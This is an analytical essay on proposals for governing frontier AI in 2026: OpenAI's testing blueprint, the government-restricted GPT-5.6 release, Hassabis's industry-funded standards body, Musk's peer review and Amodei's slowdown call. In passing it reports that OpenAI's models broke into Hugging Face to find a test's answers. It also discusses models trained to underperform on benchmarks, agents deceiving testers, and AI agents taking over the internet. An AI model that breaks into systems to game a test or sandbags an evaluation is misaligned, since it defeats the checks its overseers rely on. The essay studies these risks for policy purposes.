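OpenAI also had a financial motive to oppose a veto. It was preparing to file for a public share offering, and Rozen noted that federal requirements could reduce profits if they delayed new models or forced companies to change them. However, the same motive could have led OpenAI to oppose compulsory testing too.

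### Would the blueprint work?

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the plan provision by provision and asked what it would take to make it work. Other commentators had asked why OpenAI wrote it. Khan (2026) gave the analysis the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

#### The deadline

Khan's most serious criticism concerns the deadline. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days and it had enough staff to complete two evaluations in that time. If five companies submitted models in the same month, three could go on sale without a completed evaluation. The rule would be least effective when CAISI had the most models to evaluate, which is likely to be when several companies are racing to release more capable ones.

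More money would help, but Khan thinks the main difficulty is hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems better, provided that CAISI could not keep renewing the extension until it amounted to a veto. The law should also pause the countdown if a developer is slow to provide access. OpenAI's wording would let a company go ahead when CAISI ran late because of staffing, hardware or "other constraints", which might include delays the company had caused.

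#### The missing definitions

The blueprint uses the term "severe risk" to decide what companies must evaluate and which employees' warnings the law protects, but never defines it. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Congress could easily fix part of this problem by copying SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on casualties and damage. But that definition wouldn't help much with automated AI research, where the danger is that capabilities will advance too fast for anyone to control. A company could make alarming progress without yet hurting anyone.

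The liability rule is also incomplete. Khan notes that the blueprint focuses on how bad the harm is, whereas liability usually depends on whether a company was careless. Congress would have to decide who could sue and whether following the rules would protect a company. These choices matter more than usual because CAISI could not veto a release, so the fear of being sued is one of the few things that might stop a developer from releasing a model against its advice.

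#### The testers

The annual audits would be open to the same "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Khan adds that there are hardly any qualified auditors yet, and questions why the government should build a private industry to audit about five frontier developers. Government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

She also worries that developers would help CAISI design its measurements. "Whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," she writes. CAISI can hardly avoid asking the companies for help, since they employ most of the experts. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say.

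#### The gap between state and federal law

Congress can override state laws in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. Khan warns that if the override came first, California's law could disappear before the federal system worked.

OpenAI anticipated some of this in its blueprint, which says that Congress should override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place" and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually. There would be no gap if "in place" means that the tests are running, but Khan's worry is justified if it means only that Congress has passed the law. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is operating.

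Even then, some critics would think the exchange a bad one. thezvi feared that Congress would further weaken already weak state laws, prevent states from passing stronger ones and never return to the subject. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders, asking the government to set binding safety standards and opposing giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

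In July Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, defended a national standard by arguing that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would take money that start-ups could better spend on safety. He thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. He also wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm, so that society would rely less on accountability afterwards. But under OpenAI's plan a developer could reject CAISI's advice, and society would then have to rely almost entirely on accountability after any harm.

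### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

The government's review of GPT-5.6 soon went beyond testing. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman wrote to his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

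The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known it might need to release GPT-5.6 in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, saying that it had started with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with officials.

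OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not be "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The company cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted the administration to develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a full working attack by itself. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Thirteen days after the preview began, on July 9, OpenAI released the model to the public.

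In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right that the law required no permission. But Axios had also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI did not release it widely until they had finished.

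Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the U.S. but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

The process was fairly quick, but outsiders could not tell whether it was fair or had made GPT-5.6 any safer. The blueprint would clearly improve on this by requiring OpenAI to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. But OpenAI might not have made as many changes under it. In June the company had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate that a purely advisory test would not provide.

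### Whether OpenAI moved towards a power to block

OpenAI asked for stricter rules in late summer. In August it called on California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane asked Congress for compulsory national safety rules. The requests went further than the June blueprint in several ways, as the list in Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) shows.

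| | June blueprint | September requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A compulsory CAISI evaluation, with no power to block | "Mandatory alignment-evaluation gates" |
| Watching for misbehaviour | Outside assessors periodically review the company's monitoring | Compulsory monitoring for misalignment |
| Reporting incidents | Critical incidents involving deployed models | Also prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls |

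The September version's new duty to report is an improvement, because it probably would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The June plan might not have, since the company had not deployed the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI came closest to supporting a power to block release when it asked for "gates". Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developer intends. A gate could mean that a model that fails cannot be released, or only that the developer must complete the evaluation before release. If the developer decides whether the model has passed, the gate adds little to the promises companies already make.

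In his own statements that month, Altman put more weight on what companies could do themselves. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI would not wait for legislation before it began to slow down, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). The company had started writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to produce much more capable models. These come at an earlier stage than the blueprint's tests, but OpenAI judges them itself. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reflects the same attitude.

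On September 15 Lehane backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this OpenAI's first support for a federal audit requirement, although the blueprint had already proposed one. By December a revised version of the bill would also have let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). OpenAI had endorsed only parts of the bill in September, so its support for the audits does not show that it accepted letting the government block models.

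In October Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He thought people should accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks and scams, in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

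That distinction fits OpenAI's plan for ordinary harms, which courts and companies can deal with after a release, but it is harder to reconcile with the plan's treatment of catastrophic harms. If the public should not accept catastrophic risks, someone other than the developer needs to be able to stop a model that poses them, and Altman had not publicly said who that should be.

### A forum for countries that follow the rules

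Altman has also proposed international oversight. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI and respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, he raised the idea of an international forum over lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in France, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

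He gave more detail in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his proposal for a US-led body of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The body would set standards, analyse the abilities and risks of AI models, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman thought it could also limit the commercial pressure on AI companies to race unsafely. He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as evidence that rival powers can cooperate.

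Access to the technology would be the reward for taking part. This could be a strong incentive for a country that has no frontier models and wants the best American ones. It would have less effect on China, which builds its own, or on a country content to download Chinese open-weight models. The leading American companies already have the technology, so the forum would need some other way to make them obey.

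Checking compliance would also be hard. Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant and measure its material, but SiliconANGLE pointed out that outsiders can see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer of common standards only if the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them.

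#### The reply from Chesterman and Hall

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI. They wrote in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but his article never mentioned the United Nations. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a seat for every country, opened in Geneva the same week.

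Chesterman and Hall object that a club of powerful states and companies would make rules for people who had no say in them. Many countries cannot regulate frontier AI themselves and would import standards that others designed. Chesterman and Hall see this mainly as a conflict between public authority and private power, and only secondarily as a rivalry between America and China. They think companies should be heard but should not set the terms.

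Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common testing standards, collect evidence, share incident reports and help governments build expertise. It would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin without waiting for unanimous agreement, and the United States and China could join later.

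Their agency would represent more of the world than Altman's forum, but it might have less influence over the companies that matter most. Without American support, it could not easily make OpenAI or Anthropic let inspectors into their laboratories. Altman's forum has the opposite weakness, because the country leading it would be home to most of the companies the forum was supposed to restrain.

#### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

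By November, governments had adopted neither plan. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

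Altman wanted the United States to lead, so its absence is awkward for his proposal. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company skip any test it decides is not appropriate, so OpenAI's commitment in Paris was weaker than the one it had asked Congress to impose.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is closer to what Chesterman and Hall wanted, but he cannot make any government take part.

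## Demis Hassabis: a standards body paid for by the industry

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for the United States to set up a permanent body to test the most capable AI models. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would supervise it. The plan came two weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Hassabis called that episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

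Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later a frontier model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could sell it in the United States. That would be stricter than OpenAI's plan, which would let a developer release a model that failed, and Anthropic's framework, which relies mainly on the developer's own tests. Although Hassabis avoids the word "licence", developers would then need permission to release a frontier model.

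### The argument from uncertainty

Hassabis thinks that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is "probably only a few short years away". He expects it to have perhaps ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He says that companies and countries are racing each other, so AI is improving faster than people can understand it, and that even the experts disagree about what will happen. Given the uncertainty and the stakes, he concludes that the right strategy is "cautious optimism".

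Uncertainty justifies caution only if moving too fast could do damage that is much harder to undo than the damage from moving too slowly. If Hassabis is right that AI will speed up the discovery of new drugs, some people will die because of any delay. But he has a good case that moving too fast could do less reversible damage, since nobody can undo a pandemic, while a test might delay a company by a month.

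Suppose that delaying a new model by 30 days costs society $1 billion, and that the catastrophe a test might prevent would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the test reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show why someone can support testing even if they think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

But the same reasoning could justify a delay much longer than a 30-day test. At the same rate, a year's delay would cost about $12 billion and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a little more than 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, almost any delay might seem worthwhile. Anyone who uses this argument therefore needs a reason to limit the delay. One possible reason is that foreign competitors would not wait. A better one for Hassabis's plan is that tests provide information, which makes the next decision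 less of a guess than it would be after a pause in which nobody learned anything.

Hassabis's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say what evidence would make one necessary or whether a company could refuse.

His point about the race supports common rules more directly. A company that delays a model when its competitors don't may lose customers to them, so even a careful company has a reason to hurry. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage, but a voluntary scheme does not, because a company can still gain time by skipping the test.

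### From voluntary review to a required pass

The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The industry's money would let the body hire excellent researchers and pay for the computing that large tests require. The body would design the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on those related to national security.

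The body would also choose a set of benchmarks and the scores a model needs to count as "Frontier-class". Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computer systems, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.

In the voluntary stage, these developers would share each new model for review "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, as in President Trump's June order, although Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described it as at least 30 days.

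The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They might also check whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or deceive people. Hassabis adds good practices to the list, including watermarks on AI-generated images and written reasoning that people can read. Readable reasoning could help testers notice deception, but watermarks would not help prevent a cyberattack or an epidemic.

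Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first, because models soon get nearly full marks on old ones. The body would begin by consulting developers about the tests but would eventually write secret ones. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them well without making it any safer in other situations. The body would have to guard its secret tests carefully. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month to look for the answers to a test.

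Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", formal rules "could quickly follow". Developers would then need to pass the tests to release a frontier model in the US market. The rules could also cover foreign models and open-weight models. But he does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and a company that preferred the voluntary stage could always point to some remaining flaw. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but told *Fortune* that it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one.

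The compulsory stage would probably also need a new law. Kahn notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Congress gave it that authority to deal with securities, which do not include AI models.

Hassabis says little about models that pass and then turn out to be dangerous, the kind of problem at issue in the dispute over Fable 5. Developers would "work with" the body to fix critical weaknesses after release, but he does not propose a power to withdraw a model.

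### Benchmark scores or computing power

The California and New York laws and Anthropic's framework all use training computation to help decide which models to cover. Hassabis would use test scores instead.

| | Threshold based on benchmark scores | Threshold based on training computation |
|---|---|---|
| When a regulator can apply it | After at least part of the training | Before training starts, from the developer's plans |
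| What it catches | Models that score well, however cheaply the developer built them | Models that took a lot of computing, even if they turned out badly |
| What it misses | Dangerous abilities that the benchmarks do not measure | Capable models that took little computing |
| How a developer could avoid it | Make the model score badly on purpose | Train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give the model more computing time when it is in use |

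Test scores are closer to what regulators care about than the amount of computing used. A developer can use distillation to copy much of an expensive model's ability with far less computing. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, many people suspected it of doing this with American models, according to Kahn, though nobody had proved it. A benchmark threshold would catch a model made that way if its scores were high enough, even though a computing threshold might miss it.

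The disadvantage is that a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to get a good one. The same model can do much better with more time, better instructions or software tools. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could run the tests badly or train the model to fail certain questions. The standards body would therefore have to run the qualifying tests itself, including on models that their developers said were not at the frontier. Computing is easier to check, using records of which chips a company used and for how long, though a dishonest company could falsify those too.

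Hassabis expects companies to want to qualify for the frontier label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That may be true while testing is voluntary, and a small company might train its model on the benchmark questions to earn the label. But once failing a test meant losing the American market, companies would have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

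His plan to update the thresholds "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities" creates a more serious problem. If the qualifying scores rise as the best models improve, a model could be exempt even if it is as dangerous as one that needed testing a year earlier. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models might have today's hacking abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. By then, those models might no longer count as frontier models. The body could avoid this by setting fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities and using the moving ones only to decide who is at the frontier.

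The two methods would work better together. The body could use training computation to determine which developers have to take the qualifying tests, then use the scores to determine which models need a full review. It would also need the power to examine a model below the computing threshold if there were signs that the model was unusually capable.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposed standards body on FINRA, the private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the business.

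FINRA gets much of its power from the government. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the public to join, so an expelled firm generally cannot continue that business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. When the brokerage Alpine Securities challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Constitution probably barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could keep a company's main product off the market would raise the same constitutional question.

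This arrangement goes back to the 1930s, when Congress let the securities industry take the lead in policing itself. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used. The Cato Institute (2026), which quotes Douglas, describes how this division of labour broke down as gaps in the industry's self-policing became clear. Judging by that history, an AI body that began under light government supervision might soon be supervised more closely.

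The firms that FINRA regulates also pay for it. Member firms' regulatory fees made up $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. Fines brought in another $66 million. Critics say this funding makes FINRA too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerages ahead of investors, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

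Kahn gives the more specific example of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", which would warn investors away from them. In the first year after gaining this power, FINRA didn't label any firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, looked at public records of complaints and past violations and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokerages because its clients may sue them, but if the power was needed, it is hard to explain why FINRA never used it that year.

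### Why AI is a harder case

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which paid an average of roughly $300,000 each in regulatory fees in 2024, so no one firm can do much damage by withholding its money. If five AI companies shared the cost of a $500 million standards body equally, each would pay $100 million, and losing one would cost the body a fifth of its budget. Expelling a member would also be harder than it is for FINRA. Investors can easily find another broker, but millions of people and businesses would notice if OpenAI or Google had to withdraw its best model.

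The small number of members could help in one way, because each company has a commercial reason to point out its competitors' failures. This would not work if the companies agreed to go easy on one another.

Brokerage rules are also easier to check than rules for AI. An examiner can look at a firm's accounts to see whether it has enough capital or has misused a customer's money. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who are former officials and policy researchers, point out that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the tests, results are often reported without their uncertainty, and a developer may change a model after the test. If nobody agrees on what a good result looks like, a company can always argue that it has passed, and a lenient examiner is hard to catch.

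The victims are different too. A broker who cheats mostly harms customers, who know which firm they used and can complain. Honest firms want investors to trust the market, so they have a reason to get rid of cheats. An AI-assisted epidemic would mostly harm people who had never paid for the model and might never learn that AI was involved. AI companies would still suffer if the public turned against AI, but they have less reason to worry about harm that nobody can trace to them.

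Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public members more board seats than industry representatives, a rule much like Hassabis's. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that even public members' interests can shift.

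They suggest using money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, so that no AI company could influence the definition of "safe". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, which they have less opportunity to bias. This is better than relying on the board alone, though somebody would have to find a lasting source of outside money.

An AI standards body would also differ from FINRA in its need for secrecy. It might discover that a model could attack a power grid or break an important code, and foreign spies would want to know how. Nguyen and colleagues say that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset of this kind. The public would learn little from the tests if the security agencies took control of the results, but if the body avoided such subjects, the country might first learn about a dangerous ability from an enemy.

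### Praise from competitors

Most of the industry's leaders praised the plan. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and so did Elon Musk, who added that it was "a good starting point for discussions". Peers writes in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "important". Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed it. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

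This was unusual among such bitter competitors, but they had not all agreed to the same thing. Altman's company had said six weeks earlier that government testers should not approve or block releases, and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would give testers that power. Sacks had opposed anything resembling licensing. People who like the voluntary stage can praise the plan without accepting the rest, and calling it "thoughtful" does not commit them to supporting any of it.

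Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the plan "excellent" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* and wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems. That was a fair summary of what the leading companies said in public, but it left out their main disagreement, which is whether a failed test should stop a release.

The critics distrusted the companies' role. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation was "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. In September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs rules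 but objected to the largest companies writing them.

Gomez competes with those companies, but the worry is reasonable. Hassabis would exempt less capable models, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to meet standards that its largest competitors had helped to write. An independent majority on the board would reduce this danger, provided those members did not depend on the same companies for jobs or research money.

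Kahn objected that because the rules would apply to models for sale in the United States, they would not stop another government from building a dangerous model for its own army. Nguyen and colleagues also doubted that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Hassabis sees the body as a first step towards shared international rules, but it would have little direct influence over a country that did not want to sell AI to Americans.

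### What happened after July

The White House seemed interested at first. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, under which the SEC would supervise the body. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

The administration drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the order had too little support inside the government. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributed the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it became more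 involved.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, and on September 15 OpenAI confirmed that they were working on one. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

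According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face evaluation at first, though they might later if their models became capable enough.

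Some of this would be useful even without a government supervisor. Certification could ease the shortage of qualified AI auditors, and a common way of reporting incidents would help companies learn from one another's mistakes. If Congress later wanted compulsory tests, it could adopt standards that companies had already tried, though the companies would have written those standards for themselves.

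But SAFA would lack the features that give FINRA its authority. No law would require an AI company to join, and no agency could overrule SAFA if it was too lenient. Hassabis had proposed federal supervision and an eventual requirement that models pass testing, but the companies' plan included neither. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new institution, and doubted that another one would solve the problem.

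## Elon Musk and the White House accord: companies checking one another

Nine days after Demis Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, Elon Musk proposed a scheme that gave government a much smaller role. Competing AI companies would review one another's models before release, and officials would act only if a company failed to deal with a problem. In September 2026 Musk and five other executives signed an accord with President Trump under which each company mostly polices itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

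### From a regulator to peer review

Musk began asking for AI regulation long before ChatGPT. He suggested national or international oversight in 2014, and in 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it caused a disaster. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. He set up xAI that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. But he kept asking for rules, calling for a federal department of AI in September 2023 and supporting SB 1047 in 2024.

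By July 2026 Musk wanted the government to do far less. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised the plan he gave to *The Economist*. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Each would also give its competitors a week or two with a new model before release, so they could "keep each other honest". Musk wanted this to start immediately because he thought AI was changing so fast that even six months was a long delay. He recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

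### Whether officials can judge a model

Musk argued that officials who lack deep technical knowledge and are not building the most advanced AI would struggle to tell whether a model should be released. The order against Fable 5 gives his argument some support, because the Commerce Department forced the model offline without a published standard, over a technique that Anthropic said weaker models could match.

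But government testers have shown they can do good technical work. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have both found flaws in Anthropic's safeguards. Officials also know things that AI companies do not. Much detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, for example, so a competitor's reviewers might not recognise a dangerous answer.

Musk's plan would also need the expertise he thinks the government lacks. For example, Google's reviewers might report that a new xAI model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and xAI might reply that the same advice is in any textbook. Under Musk's plan, an official who had never tested the model would have to decide who was right, with only a few days to learn about it before the launch.

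### Whether competitors would be honest

Competitors clearly have the skill to test a model, but it is less certain that they would report their findings honestly. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model with a moderate flaw that takes two weeks to fix, and each discovers the other's flaw.

| | B reports A's flaw | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports B's flaw** | Both launches are two weeks late; both flaws get fixed | Only B is late; A's flaw reaches the public |
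| **A keeps quiet** | Only A is late; B's flaw reaches the public | Neither is late; both flaws reach the public |

If two companies review each other only once, each does better by reporting the other's flaw, whatever the other does, because it delays a competitor without hurting itself. Both flaws get fixed, which is the result Musk expects. But these companies would review each other several times a year. They would soon learn that reporting a flaw leads the other company to report one in return, and that both can avoid delays by keeping quiet. Keeping quiet would then be the best arrangement for the companies, but it would leave both flaws unfixed, which is the worst result for the public.

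Five companies would find it harder than two to keep such an understanding, since any of them could break it. A company with no model close to release would also have little to fear from retaliation. Peer review would therefore probably catch some flaws, especially ones so serious that the public would blame a reviewer for hiding them, but it would be less reliable for moderate flaws.

Reviewers might also exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor. The closest real case is the Amazon report that preceded the order against Fable 5. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, and there is no evidence that its researchers acted in bad faith. But a disputed report from one company helped keep another company's product off the market. Penalties for false alarms would discourage abuse, but also discourage reviewers from raising concerns they could not yet prove.

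In a week or two, a competitor could also ask the model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, or bring forward a launch after seeing what the rival model could do. The most advanced companies would reveal the most, so xAI would probably learn more from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than those companies would learn from xAI's. A developer could limit reviewers' questions and make them work on its own computers, but these limits would make flaws easier to miss.

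AI companies already tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's xAI is not a member. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, the members do not share unreleased models with one another.

The difference makes commercial sense. Google loses little by warning the others about a new jailbreak and may get a useful warning in return, but an unreleased model is a trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 by testing the safety of each other's models and publishing the results, but those models were already on sale. This is good evidence that competitors will exchange warnings, but much weaker evidence that they would share a model before its release.

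### The September calls to slow down

Less than two months after Musk's interview, the leading companies were discussing a slowdown in AI development, a more drastic step than peer review. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The next day, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

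Amodei had the most detailed plan. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic would do this whether or not others followed. He also wanted the companies to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments.

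Amodei then described three agreements that democracies might reach with authoritarian governments such as China's. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

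AI progress is much harder to measure than missiles are to count. Even with weeks of access to Anthropic, METR could give only a rough estimate of how much the company had sped up. An inspector with less access to a Chinese laboratory could hardly tell whether it was keeping to a limit. The ban on dangerous uses would also be hard to verify, but neither side would gain much by breaking it.

Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He asked for less from the government than Amodei did, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting. Musk also backed Amodei's call, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

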